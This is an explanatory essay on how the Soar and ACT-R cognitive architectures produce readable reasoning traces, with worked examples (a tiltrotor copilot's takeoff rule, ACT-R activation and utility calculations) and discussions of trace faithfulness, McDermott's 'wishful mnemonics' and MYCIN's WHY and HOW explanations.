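# Readable reasoning traces in cognitive architectures, and what was lost when AI moved to neural networks

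## How Soar and ACT-R produce a readable record of their reasoning

A cognitive architecture is a set of memories and processes that stays fixed from one task to the next. People use it to program artificial agents or models of human thought by supplying knowledge, largely as if-then rules. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar and ACT-R. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives its original purpose as problem solving across many tasks and by many methods. By version 4, the *Soar User's Manual* (Laird, 1986) described it as an architecture for problem solving and learning. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R from his earlier models of human memory and skill. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022), the main goal for ACT-R has been to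 model human behaviour, and for Soar to build general AI agents, though researchers have used each for both purposes. The ACT-R tutorial (2011) presents the software as a runnable theory of human cognition, in which a model may explain how people perform one task and predict how they will perform others.

Soar and ACT-R work on explicit goals, facts and rules, written in symbols that a programmer can read. Each decision therefore leaves a record, called a symbolic trace, of the rules applied, the options considered and the resulting changes to memory.

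### Production rules and working memory

Working memory is a symbolic description of the agent's current sensor data, its goals and what it has worked out so far. In Soar, it consists of triples, each with an identifier, an attribute and a value. The triple (S1 ^flight-mode vertical) records that the flight mode in situation S1 is vertical, and the caret marks the attribute. A value can be the identifier of another object with its own triples, so the triples form a graph. Everything in the graph can be reached from a node called the state.

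A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match what working memory currently holds. Programmers then say that the rule fires. A good specimen comes from an experimental copilot that Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, wrote in Soar for short passenger flights over cities. The copilot ran in a flight simulator, in a tiltrotor aircraft that can rise vertically and then fly forward like an aeroplane, and a human pilot kept the final say. One of its rules has the name propose\*takeoff. In words:

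> If the current state has the name "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical, and the throttle reading in the flight data is below 0.9, then print the throttle reading and propose an operator named "takeoff".

In Soar, an operator is a candidate action or reasoning step. The rule only proposes takeoff as a possible next step, and other parts of the system determine whether the agent takes off.

The rule uses a variable in place of the English phrase "the throttle reading", and the variable stands for whatever number the flight data contain at that moment. Variables let a single rule cover many cases. In the standard teaching example for Soar, the agent has to stack three blocks that lie on a table. A proposal rule with variables for the blocks fires once for each of the six possible moves (each block onto either of the other two), which gives the agent six operators to choose from.

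### Soar's decision cycle

Soar repeats one cycle. The cycle starts with input, when new sensor data enter working memory. For the copilot, these data include throttle, altitude, airspeed and a measure of sensor error.

Next, all rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some only draw inferences. In Laird's example, a robot has a rule that marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than eight inches away, so other rules can test for "close enough" and ignore the distance. Other rules propose operators or compare the proposed operators. One rule's result can complete the conditions of another, so firing continues in waves until there are no new matches. Results from this phase stay in memory only while the conditions of the rules that produced them hold. If the throttle reading climbs to 0.9, for example, the takeoff proposal disappears automatically.

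A fixed procedure then selects one operator using preferences, which are short statements in which a rule marks an operator as a candidate or ranks it. A proposal creates an "acceptable" preference, which only makes the operator a candidate. Further rules can reject, prohibit or require a candidate, rank it above or below a particular rival, label it best or worst overall, or declare that the choice does not matter. The Soar manual gives the order in which these preferences are applied. The procedure first looks for a required operator. If there is none, it collects the acceptable candidates and removes any that have a "prohibit" or "reject" preference. It then drops those that are worse than some other candidate, keeps only the "best" ones if there are any, and sets aside the "worst". It stops as soon as a single candidate remains. If several remain and the preferences declare them all indifferent,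 as with the six block moves, Soar by default picks one at random. A rule author may be surprised that an operator ranked better than a "best" one wins, which happens because the procedure compares pairs before it considers "best" labels.

If a second rule had proposed that the copilot hover while the takeoff proposal still stood, the two operators would tie without further preferences. A third rule that ranks takeoff above hovering once the pilot has agreed to depart would break the tie, and a detailed trace would contain that rule's name.

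After Soar selects an operator, the rules that test for it fire and carry it out, either by changing working memory or by placing a command for the outside world there. Unlike the proposals, these changes persist after the rule that made them stops matching, which is how the agent remembers what it has done. In the output phase, the commands go to the motors, or to the simulator in the copilot's case, and the cycle begins again.

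Laird contrasts Soar with rule-based systems that select and fire one rule per cycle, where a single rule contains both the grounds for considering an action and the action itself. Soar keeps these in separate rules. This helps someone reading the trace, because they can look up separately why Soar considered an action, why it preferred that action, and how it carried it out.

Rules create their preferences independently of one another, and nothing guarantees that the preferences add up to a decision. When they do not, Soar has reached an impasse. There are several ways to get there:

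- No rule proposes an operator.
- Two or more candidates tie.
- The preferences contradict each other, with A better than B and B better than A.
- More than one operator carries a "require" preference, or the same operator carries both "require" and "prohibit".
- Soar has selected an operator, but no rule can carry it out at once.

Soar responds to an impasse by opening a substate, a subordinate problem that contains a description of the impasse and a link to the state above it. The same cycle runs inside the substate, with its own proposals and preferences, until it produces a result that lets the decision above go through. If the substate reaches an impasse, Soar opens another one beneath it. Laird describes a robot that wants to reach a distant room but has no rules for ranking the adjacent rooms. In the substate, the robot can use its internal models to imagine each move, judge which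 one brings it closer, and create the missing preference. Soar also opens a substate for an abstract operator such as "fetch", because no single rule can carry it out and the robot has to break it down into finding the object, going to it, picking it up and coming back. Soar can compile the work of a substate into a learned rule, so that the agent avoids the same impasse next time.

An impasse often marks a point where the agent had no applicable rule. The Soar tutorial page *Simple External Interaction* shows this with a small creature that moves around a grid and eats. Its three rules send it to a neighbouring square with food. Once it has eaten everything within reach, the trace fills with new states (S6, S7, S8 and so on), which the tutorial advises beginners to read as a sign that the creature does not know what to do.

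### The takeoff rule in a trace

Soar's *trace* command controls how much of this a person sees, with levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, Soar prints nothing about its internal workings. Level 1, the default, shows only the selected operators and the new states. Level 2 adds the phases of the cycle, level 3 the names of rules as they fire and retract, level 4 the changes to working memory, and level 5 the preferences.

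The trace below is an illustration in a simplified form of Soar's own layout. The agent has two rules, propose\*takeoff and apply\*takeoff, the second of which opens the throttle fully. The second rule and the readings are invented. Working memory already holds the state name "takeoff" and the flight mode "vertical". S1 is the state, F1 the flight data, O1 the operator and I3 the place for outgoing commands. The arrow => marks an addition to memory, <= marks a removal, and a plus sign marks a candidate operator.

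```
--- input ---
=> (F1 ^throttle 0.4)
--- proposal ---
Firing propose*takeoff
Throttle 0.4
=> (S1 ^operator O1 +)
=> (O1 ^name takeoff)
--- decision ---
1: O: O1 (takeoff)
--- application ---
Firing apply*takeoff
=> (I3 ^set-throttle 1.0)
--- output ---

--- input ---
<= (F1 ^throttle 0.4)
=> (F1 ^throttle 1.0)
--- proposal ---
Retracting propose*takeoff
<= (S1 ^operator O1 +)
--- decision ---
2: ==>S: S2 (state no-change)
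```

Even someone who has never programmed in Soar can get a good deal out of these lines.

| Question | Answer in the trace |
|---|---|
| What did the agent decide? | It selected takeoff, at decision 1. |
| Why did takeoff come up? | The rule propose\*takeoff fired, on a throttle reading of 0.4. |
| Did anything compete with it? | No. O1 is the only candidate. |
| Why did the proposal lapse? | The reading rose to 1.0, and the rule asks for less than 0.9. |
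| What happened then? | No rule had anything to propose, so Soar opened a substate. |

The text of the rule, unlike the trace alone, lets a reader work out without running the program that propose\*takeoff would not have fired with a reading of 0.95 or with the flight mode at "horizontal". In this two-rule agent, that means the agent would not have selected takeoff. In the full copilot, the reader would first have to check that no other rule proposes the same operator.

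Soar also has tools for examining an agent's reasoning in more detail. In *Debugging guidance*, Marinier recommends a command that lists an item in working memory with the name of the rule that created it. A breakpoint can halt the agent just before a given rule fires, so the programmer can inspect the situation the rule is about to act on. Soar can also store a snapshot of its main state after every decision, and a person can later reconstruct a course of action from these snapshots.

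However, the record covers only the reasoning done inside the architecture. In the copilot, a separate Java program calculates how far the position sensors disagree and passes the results to Soar as input. A trace would show the copilot reacting to an error value above the limit, but a reader would have to look at the Java code to learn how that value was calculated.

### ACT-R's buffers and its one rule at a time

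Soar sets no limit on the number of triples in working memory, whereas ACT-R confines working memory to a fixed set of buffers, through which the parts of the architecture communicate. Typically, one buffer holds the current goal, another holds whatever the model has just recalled, and others serve perception and movement. Each buffer holds one item at a time, which is a bundle of labelled values. The model's knowledge of the world is in a long-term store of facts, and the model must fetch a fact into a buffer before any rule can test it.

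For example, a model of a child adding three and four might start with the two numbers and an empty place for the sum in its goal buffer. The first rule matches this state and requests a stored fact about three and four. The memory returns "3 + 4 = 7" to the retrieval buffer. A second rule matches both the goal and the retrieved fact, and copies the seven into the empty place. A last rule then sends the command to speak the answer.

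In each cycle, ACT-R selects and carries out one of the rules that match, which represents about 50 milliseconds in a model of human behaviour. The trace is therefore a simple sequence of one rule, perhaps a retrieval, then the next rule. It tends to contain many retrievals because the buffers are so small that models keep their intermediate results in the store of facts. ACT-R selects each rule by combining its degree of match with a number called its utility, which the rules cannot inspect. Soar would rank takeoff above hovering with a named rule, whereas in ACT-R the same ranking would usually depend on one number being larger than another.

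### The contrast with neural networks, and the claim that follows from it

A neural network doing the copilot's job would receive the same readings as numbers, 0.4 for the throttle and perhaps 1 for vertical flight. Each layer would multiply its inputs by its own weights, which were set in training, add up the products, apply a simple function to the sums and pass the results to the next layer. One number in the last layer would represent takeoff. An engineer could keep a complete and exact log of every step, but it would consist of numbers such as 0.13, −2.07 and 0.88, with no labels like "flight mode" and no rule to point to. A large language model, a network that learns to continue text, has billions of weights.

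This contrast underlies a familiar claim about the history of AI, that the field once had systems whose reasoning people could read and gave up that transparency when it moved to neural networks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit rule-based architectures with behaviour "that is understandable to the program operator". *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the "human-legible rules" of production systems with the "uninterpretable parameters" of language models, and calls this opaqueness the models' primary disadvantage. According to the paper, the architectures lost ground in AI because they worked only in domains that logical predicates could describe and needed many rules written in advance.

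The claim is plausible, and the takeoff trace is about as good an advertisement for it as one could wish. But it runs together several questions that can have different answers:

- Did the rule in the trace really cause the decision? In the two-rule agent it plainly did. Where a hidden number such as ACT-R's utility tips the choice, the matter is less clear.
- What do the names mean, and why is the rule there? The word "takeoff" has no meaning for Soar, which would run just as well on any other label. And the trace shows that the limit of 0.9 applied, but gives no reason for choosing 0.9 over 0.8.
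- Could people make use of such traces when an agent had thousands of rules instead of two?
- Does the record stay readable once the agent starts to write rules of its own?
- Can anyone prove that the agent will never take a certain action? This asks for more than an account of what it did on one occasion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attempted it for the copilot, with an automatic translation of its rules into a formal model.
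- How much can people read in a language model today, either in the reasoning that it writes out before an answer or in the numbers inside it? The size of the loss depends on this as much as on anything about Soar.
- Could a readable system have matched what neural networks can do? If it could not, the move gave up legibility only at a level of ability that AI has since left behind, and the more useful question is whether some newer design can keep its reasoning readable without falling back to that level.

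## Whether the trace records what caused the decision

Faithfulness is the degree to which a record reports what caused a decision. An investigator can test it by changing the situation and running the decision again. Removing a factor that the record lists as a cause should change the decision, and changing a factor that it omits should not. The takeoff trace does well on both tests in its two-rule agent. It includes the throttle reading, and the agent would not have selected takeoff if that reading had been 0.95. It omits the altitude, which would not have changed the selection at any value.

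*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) applies the first half of this test in Debrief, a program that explains the actions of a fighter pilot simulated in Soar. Debrief counts a factor as critical if the decision would have been different without it, and looks for such factors by replaying the decision with parts of the situation removed.

The test can miss causes if it removes only one factor at a time and a decision has more causes than it needs. Suppose that two of the copilot's rules rank takeoff above hovering, one because the pilot has agreed to depart and one because the battery is running low. If both fire, neither factor is critical by itself, because the other is enough to produce the same decision. A trace that lists both rules is still correct, but an investigator would have to remove both factors together to see the decision change.

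### A log of the execution itself

Soar prints the line "Firing propose\*takeoff" because it has matched the rule and is carrying it out. The line is a by-product of the decision, not an explanation written afterwards. A pilot who explains a manoeuvre after landing may give an account that differs from what went on in his head at the time. Similarly, the reasoning that a language model writes out may differ from the process that produced its answer.

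A rule trace therefore rarely includes something that did not happen. Barring a bug in Soar, every rule in the trace did fire. The usual problem is that the trace leaves things out. Some omissions depend only on the trace level, and a higher level fills them in. Others come from the design of the architectures, which use numbers to settle some of the choices that rules leave open.

### Activation and what an ACT-R model recalls

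*An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) separates a symbolic level of facts, buffers and rules from a sub-symbolic level of numbers. The numbers determine how long things take, which fact the model recalls and which of several matching rules it applies. Laird describes a "wall" between the two levels in both ACT-R and Soar. The architecture updates the numbers as a side effect of running the model, and rules can neither test nor directly change them.

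Publications differ somewhat on the equations. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) says that important parts of the definition, such as a decay rate, vary between sources without explanation. The equations for activation and utility below come from *How to Model the Neurocognitive Dynamics of Decision Making* (Dimov, Khader and colleagues, 2019), a guide to ACT-R for researchers who study decisions.

Every stored fact has an activation, which stands for how likely the model is to need that fact now. It is the sum of a base level, a contribution from the current context and random noise. The base level depends on the model's past encounters with the fact:

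```
B = ln( t1^(-d) + t2^(-d) + ... + tn^(-d) )
```

Here t1 to tn are the times since each of the n encounters, and d is the rate of forgetting. *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* (Brasoveanu, 2015) gives 0.5 as the usual value of d, so each encounter contributes 1 divided by the square root of its age. When a rule requests a fact, the memory returns the matching fact with the highest activation, provided that activation is above a threshold. More active facts also come back faster.

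Suppose the child in the addition model has met "3 + 4 = 7" twice, 100 and 400 seconds ago, and a classmate's mistake, "3 + 4 = 8", once, 25 seconds ago. The correct fact has a base level of ln(0.10 + 0.05), or about −1.90, and the mistake has one of ln(0.20), or about −1.61. The context favours neither fact, since both contain a three and a four. If the threshold is low enough for either to be recalled, and we ignore noise, the model recalls eight. If the request had come 1,000 seconds later, with no further encounters, the base levels would have been about −2.87 for the correct fact and −3.47 for the mistake, and the model would have recalled seven.

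The rules, the goal and the stored facts are the same in both cases. The two traces would show the same request, followed by an eight in one and a seven in the other. The passage of time caused the difference, but it would appear only in the clock readings beside the lines, with no indication that it mattered.

### Utility and which rule an ACT-R model applies

The utility by which ACT-R chooses between matching rules moves up or down with the rewards that follow a rule's use:

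```
U(n) = U(n-1) + α [ R(n) - U(n-1) ]
```

U(n) is the utility after the rule's nth application, R(n) is the reward for that application, and α sets how far the utility moves towards the latest reward. If α is 0.2 and a rule with a utility of 4 earns a reward of 9, its utility rises to 5.

As Laird explains, a reward updates every rule that has fired since the last reward. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of course notes, adds that ACT-R first reduces the reward for each rule by the time since that rule fired. If the addition model earns a reward of 10 for saying "seven", a rule that fired two seconds earlier gets 8. The rule gets this credit because it fired shortly before a success, whether or not it contributed anything. A high utility is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused the rewards.

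The same notes give an older utility formula, U = PG − C, in which P is the rule's success rate, G is the value of the goal and C is the average time spent. This formula kept more information for a reader than the current one, which keeps only the total utility. With G at 20, a slow, reliable rule (P = 0.9, C = 13) and a quick, unreliable one (P = 0.5, C = 5) both have a utility of 5, but a reader can tell them apart by looking up P and C.

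ACT-R does not always apply the rule with the highest utility. It first adds a random number to each, drawn from a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one) whose width depends on a parameter s. The rule with the highest sum then fires. To a close approximation, rule i wins with probability

```
P(i) = e^( Ui / (√2·s) )  /  sum over all matching rules j of e^( Uj / (√2·s) )
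```

Take two matching rules with utilities of 5 and 4, and let s be 0.5. The product √2·s is then about 0.71, so the first rule's lead of 1 becomes a lead of 1.41 in the exponent. Since e^1.41 is about 4.1, the odds are 4.1 to 1, which gives the first rule a probability of about 0.80. (An exact calculation from the two random terms gives 0.79.)

The trace shows which rule won. That rule had better odds because its utility was 5 and the other's was 4, but it won partly by luck. Two runs from the same starting point would end with different rules nearly one time in three. *simple utility learning*, a page of the documentation for a Python version of ACT-R, explains that the noise controls how often the model explores by trying a rule other than the one with the highest utility. The model may have picked the second rule because of a random draw.

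A developer can have the ACT-R software print a rule's utility. A log that contained the utilities and the random draws would pass both halves of the causal test, but it would be of limited help, because nobody can recover a rule's history of rewards from its utility. With α at 0.2, the latest reward counts for 20 per cent of the utility, the one before it for 16 per cent, the one before that for 12.8 per cent, and so on. A rule whose utility is now 5 may have risen from 4 on a reward of 9, fallen from 6 on a reward of 1, or earned exactly 5 every time. A weight in a neural network sums up its history in much the same way, but ACT-R has one utility per rule, and the rule's conditions remain readable.

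### Soar's numeric preferences

Numbers play a smaller part in Soar's decisions. Besides symbolic preferences, a rule can create a numeric preference, which represents the future reward the agent expects from an operator in the current situation. Laird calls such rules RL rules, after reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward. After the agent carries out an operator, Soar adjusts the numbers in the RL rules that supported it, using the reward received and the reward expected from the next operator.

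Numeric preferences influence a decision only when the symbolic ones don't settle it. Laird's robot can learn from reward whether to approach an object fast or slowly, while ordinary rules prevent collisions from the start. This division helps a reader of the trace, because a decision about safety can depend entirely on named rules even in an agent that learns from reward.

Several RL rules can support the same operator, and Soar adds up their values. Suppose takeoff gets 0.3 from a rule that tests for vertical flight and 0.4 from a rule that tests for the pilot's agreement, while hovering gets 0.5 from a single rule. A full trace lists all three numbers, so the reader can see that takeoff leads by 0.7 to 0.5 and would have trailed without the pilot's agreement. ACT-R's single utility can't be broken down this way, because no part of it is tied to a particular feature of the situation. But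 Soar's trace does not show why the pilot's agreement is worth 0.4. That value depends partly on past rewards and partly on the values that other RL rules held for the operators that came next.

Soar's long-term memory for general facts has the same gap as ACT-R, because activation influences recall there too. Laird's example is an agent that looks up the concept "bank". It is more likely to retrieve the financial institution if it has recently dealt with one, and the riverbank if it is canoeing.

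### Decisions that depend on something absent

Traces are also less informative when a decision depends on something being absent. Laird describes a rule that proposes moving forward if the robot sees the object it wants, is lined up with it, is not yet close enough to pick it up, and has nothing in the way. The last two conditions are met when working memory does not contain certain items. A trace lists what enters and leaves working memory, so an obstacle that never entered it does not produce a line. A reader can learn from the rule that the robot needed a clear path, but cannot learn from the rule or the trace whether the path was clear or the camera had missed a chair.

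The same goes for rules that did not fire. Suppose the full copilot has a rule that prohibits takeoff while an engine warning is on. On a normal flight, the absence of a warning is then as much a cause of takeoff as the throttle reading, yet it appears neither in the trace nor in the text of propose\*takeoff. Almost any record of a large agent would fail the second half of the causal test if it were applied strictly, because someone can usually think of an absent thing that would have changed the decision, so it is more sensible to apply it only to what was present. To investigate absent causes, a developer can use Soar's *matches* command, which prints how far a rule's conditions are currently met, but the developer must already suspect a particular rule.

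Debrief has a similar weakness. Johnson concedes that it may miss a factor when the agent made its decision because some condition was absent. The learning mechanism Debrief relies on cannot always trace back through such conditions. Soar programmers get round this by writing an explicit value such as "unknown" into working memory, which gives Debrief something to remove.

### What the agent itself can inspect

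A developer can print any rule in a Soar agent, but the agent's own rules cannot examine one another. Johnson describes this limitation as deliberate, since people also find it hard to introspect on their own memory processes. Debrief runs inside the agent, so it has to find out by experiment what a developer could look up. The agent also cannot read its own activations and reward values. According to Laird, it can learn about such numbers only indirectly, for example by noticing how long a recall took.

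If a Soar agent explained a decision in its own words, the explanation would therefore be a reconstruction. It could be a good one, but it would need the same testing as an explanation from a person or a language model. Only the log that the architecture prints is part of the execution.

### Faithfulness to human thought

The copilot's trace only has to report accurately what the program did. In a model of human thought, even an accurate trace may differ from how people do the same task, so the model also has to be checked against evidence from people.

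Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began to collect such evidence in the late 1950s. They asked people to think aloud while solving problems and wrote down what they said. In one study they compared the transcript of a student working on a logic exercise with the trace of their program, the General Problem Solver, checking step by step whether the program pursued the same subgoals in the same order. Their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) uses puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. A solver may remark early on that T must be zero, because 5 and 5 make 10. Newell and Simon treated each such remark as evidence of what the solver knew at that moment. They graphed these states of knowledge, including the points where the solver backed up, and wrote production rules that would lead from one state to the next. People mention facts and goals when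 they think aloud, but they do not recite rules, so Newell and Simon had to infer the rules. The comparison could therefore only show that the program and the person passed through similar states.

It also depended on whether people's reports could be trusted. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Simon answered with an account of which reports to trust. People can say what is in their short-term memory while they work, which may slow them down but otherwise changes little. Asking them for reasons makes them add inferences and can change how they do the task. If they are asked long afterwards, they tend to reconstruct what they were thinking. Well-practised steps may bypass short-term memory, and then people cannot report them. In the terms of a cognitive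 architecture, thinking aloud reveals part of what is in working memory, but not the rules and numbers that act on it.

John Anderson raised a more general difficulty in his 1978 paper *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. Psychologists were then divided over whether people imagine things in a picture-like or sentence-like form. In a well-known experiment, people judging whether two drawings showed the same object took longer the further one object was turned relative to the other, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads. Anderson argued that such behaviour could not settle the dispute, because a theory consists of a representation and the processes that work on it, and a suitable change in the processes can make up for any difference in the representation.

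His argument works as follows. Let the first theory encode what a person sees by a process E, transform the result by T and turn it into a response by D. Now take a second representation, and suppose there is a translation f that matches each item in the first representation with exactly one in the second, with a reverse translation f⁻¹. The second theory can then use these processes:

- To encode, apply E and then f.
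- To transform, apply f⁻¹, then T, then f.
- To respond, apply f⁻¹ and then D.

When the steps run in order, every f is followed by an f⁻¹ that undoes it, leaving only E, T and D. The two theories therefore predict the same response to anything a person could see. For example, a theory of sentence-like descriptions could store the object's angle as a number and change it in small steps, which would also take longer for larger angles.

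Critics including Zenon Pylyshyn objected that the second theory may need contrived processes, and that its steps need not take the same time as the first theory's. Anderson allowed that simplicity and efficiency could be reasons to prefer one theory, and that physiological data might decide between them. The objection about contrived processes has some force against the most artificial cases, but it does not help much in choosing between two ordinary programs that reach the same answers in about the same time, which is the choice ACT-R modelers usually face.

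ACT-R researchers have since turned to brain data. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues associate the architecture's modules with distinct regions of the cortex, so a model also predicts when each region should be active. Dimov and colleagues applied these predictions to an experiment in which 17 people memorised four attributes of each of 16 fictitious companies, then judged which of two companies was more likely to succeed. The experimenters told them to decide by going through the attributes in order of importance and stopping at the first one on which the companies differed.

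Even with the strategy fixed in advance, Dimov and colleagues could write seven different ACT-R versions of it. They selected the one whose predictions best fitted the brain scans. Each version would have produced a trace faithful to its own program, but at most one could have matched the participants' thinking in every step. Dimov and colleagues also point out that a running program contains many details that are not in the psychological theory and that its builder had to supply. A trace prints these details alongside the ones that come from the theory.

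The brain scans narrowed the choice, but they are a coarse check on a trace. The best of the seven versions may still be worse than one that nobody has written, and the comparison assumes that the researchers assigned the modules to the right brain regions. Timing is another limit, because the scanner measures a change in blood supply that peaks about six seconds after a region becomes active, whereas an ACT-R rule takes 50 milliseconds. The scans can favour one pattern of reading, recall and response over another, but they cannot confirm the individual rules.

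## The meaning of the names and the reasons behind the rules

A trace can list every cause of a decision correctly and still mislead, because people read its words as English, while Soar only matches strings. A trace also doesn't contain the reason for any rule. It would look the same whether the programmer took a rule's throttle limit from flight tests or guessed it.

### McDermott's warning about names

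The classic warning about names is "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a 1976 paper by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. According to Ireson-Paine, in a summary with the same title, the paper makes fun of three bad habits in the field, which McDermott confessed to having himself. One is the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer wants code to do instead of what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The researcher thereby assumes what he ought to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 "implements some part of understanding".

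Data can have flattering names too. Some AI programs of the time stored knowledge as a semantic network, in which labelled links join named items. Such a network might contain an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes McDermott's proposed test, which puts generated symbols such as G1073 in key places to see whether the programmer "still admires his system". Yudkowsky writes that the deleted words "don't grow back", so once all the names are gone, nobody can tell from the network whether the link concerned happiness or hamburgers.

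The test challenges the claim that symbolic systems are transparent, because much of what makes the takeoff trace easy to read is English that a programmer typed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further, arguing that symbolic models are no more interpretable than neural ones.

### The takeoff rule with its names removed

Suppose someone replaces every name in the copilot with a random symbol, and makes the same replacements in the code that passes readings in and commands out. The takeoff rule now has the name G7, and its content is:

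> If the current state has G1 equal to G2 and G3 equal to G4, and the G6 of its G5 is below 0.9, then print that number and propose an operator with G1 equal to G2.

The copilot flies as before. Its trace has the same lines in the same order, and each line is as faithful as it was, because a G6 reading of 0.95 would still have prevented the proposal. The number 0.9 and the comparison are unchanged. The words "state", "operator" and "propose" stay because they are part of Soar, whose fixed procedures determine what they mean. An operator is whatever the preferences rank and the decision procedure selects, so the term would pass McDermott's test under any name.

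The programmer's own names do less well, though some of them do better than others.

| Old name | New name | What a reader could still find out |
|---|---|---|
| throttle | G6 | It is a number that arrives with the sensor data. Moving the throttle in the simulator would soon reveal what it measures. |
| vertical | G4 | It is a value of G3. A reader could compare it with the way the aircraft is flying. |
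| takeoff | G2 | It labels both a state and an operator. No single sensor reading corresponds to it, so the reader has to watch what the agent does after selecting it. |
| propose\*takeoff | G7 | Nothing. Soar uses the name of a rule only to tell it from other rules. |

In the two-rule agent, selecting G2 leads only to a command for full throttle, so "open the throttle" would be a fair name for it. "Takeoff" suggests more, such as checking that the way is clear and climbing to a safe height, and McDermott would have called that name wishful. In the full copilot, other rules might do enough of these things to justify it.

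Swapping names is a harsher test than scrambling them. If a programmer exchanged "takeoff" and "landing" throughout the agent, the trace would read "landing" each time the aircraft took off, but everything it implied about causes would still be correct. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) includes a dialogue about a similar case, SkinVision, a program that gives doctors an analysis of a patient's skin. One speaker argues that the program's output words get their meaning from what the programmer did, not from anything in the program, since the programmer could as easily have made it print that a suspect was guilty of murder, or blink a red light.

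### How rules and sensors limit what a name can mean

HAPPINESS is easy to criticise because it has only one link to anything else. Yudkowsky contrasts such a symbol with a belief that comes from experience and is connected to other knowledge, the senses and action. A person who has watched a beaver chew through a log will recognise the animal under any name, whereas someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not. The copilot's throttle symbol has connections of this kind, so if its name were removed, at least a reader with access to the simulator could recover it.

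Rules and facts also limit what a symbol can stand for, even without sensors. Suppose that the ACT-R model of addition stores every sum from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and that someone replaces all its numbers with random symbols. A patient reader can work out which number each symbol replaced. Zero is the symbol that leaves every other unchanged, one is the only other symbol that is never the sum of two non-zero numbers, two is one plus one, and so on. But the whole table would fit the multiplication of powers of two equally well, so the fact that the programmer wrote as 3 + 4 = 7 could also mean 8 × 16 = 128. The model's spoken output, "seven", shows that the programmer's reading is the right one.

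Hand-written rules sometimes define a term completely, as Laird's eight-inch rule does for "close enough". Names that depend on code outside the architecture are at the other extreme. If the Java program that calculates the copilot's measure of sensor error had a bug, the symbol would stand for whatever the faulty calculation produced.

The reply to McDermott therefore holds for many of the names in a working agent, but it has to be argued separately for each one. A name in a hand-written rule is usually decent evidence of what the programmer intended, because a programmer who mixed up "takeoff" and "landing" would struggle to debug the agent. It is much weaker evidence that the rules add up to the thing named. Neural network researchers also use wishful names. Mitchell counts "learning" itself as a wishful mnemonic, along with benchmark names that imply a test of reading comprehension.

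### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

Even a name that fits perfectly does not explain why a rule is right. The best-known study of this problem concerns MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to identify infections and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, not a cognitive architecture. It used several hundred rules from physicians to give advice in one specialist field, and its designers did not present it as a model of thought or a general basis for agents.

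MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal and turned the conditions of those rules into new goals. When it needed a fact that only the doctor had, it printed a question, and the doctor could reply with WHY.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show a consultation in which question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The reply to WHY gives the current goal, to determine the organism's category, and then the rule in use. It separates the conditions MYCIN has already established (a negative Gram stain, a rod shape, and the ability to grow with or without oxygen) from the one still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8, where 1 means certainty, that the organism belongs to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae.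 A further WHY gives the next goal, which is to identify the organism, and MYCIN needs the category for that.

HOW works in the opposite direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites rule 27, which supports that conclusion at 0.8 and a rival one at 0.2. When the doctor asks about the Gram stain, MYCIN displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

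These answers come from a tree that MYCIN builds during the consultation. Each node records a goal, the question or rules that MYCIN tried in order to reach it, and whether each rule succeeded. MYCIN answers WHY by reading up the tree and HOW by reading down it. Each rule is built from a set of 60 basic functions, and MYCIN produces the English by filling in the blanks in each function's sentence template. For example, it translates the code `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` into a sentence about strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is Neisseria.

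MYCIN's answers are faithful in the same way as a Soar trace because it produces them from the rules it is applying and the record of what it has done. They are also easier to read. If people needed only faithful, readable reports of rules, MYCIN should have satisfied them.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzling over a single rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. (He remembers the age limit as seven.) In an article of 1983, which he later edited as a book chapter, Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, fills in the missing steps:

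```
tetracycline in a young child
  -> chelation of the drug in growing bones
  -> discoloured teeth
  -> an undesirable change in the body
  -> do not give tetracycline
```

Tetracycline ends up in developing bone through chelation, a form of chemical binding. It can turn the permanent teeth black, and the rule depends on the social fact that people do not want black teeth. MYCIN contains none of this. It could report that it had withheld tetracycline because the patient was six, but repeated WHY questions would only have led to the goals that the decision served.

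A doctor who knows the causal chain behind a rule can tell when to break it. Tetracycline can discolour a child's teeth, but that matters much less when the infection might kill the child. Clancey gives another example, a type of meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. It appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the organisms there. Someone who understood how the disease spread could make sense of this, but a program with only a rule about travel could not.

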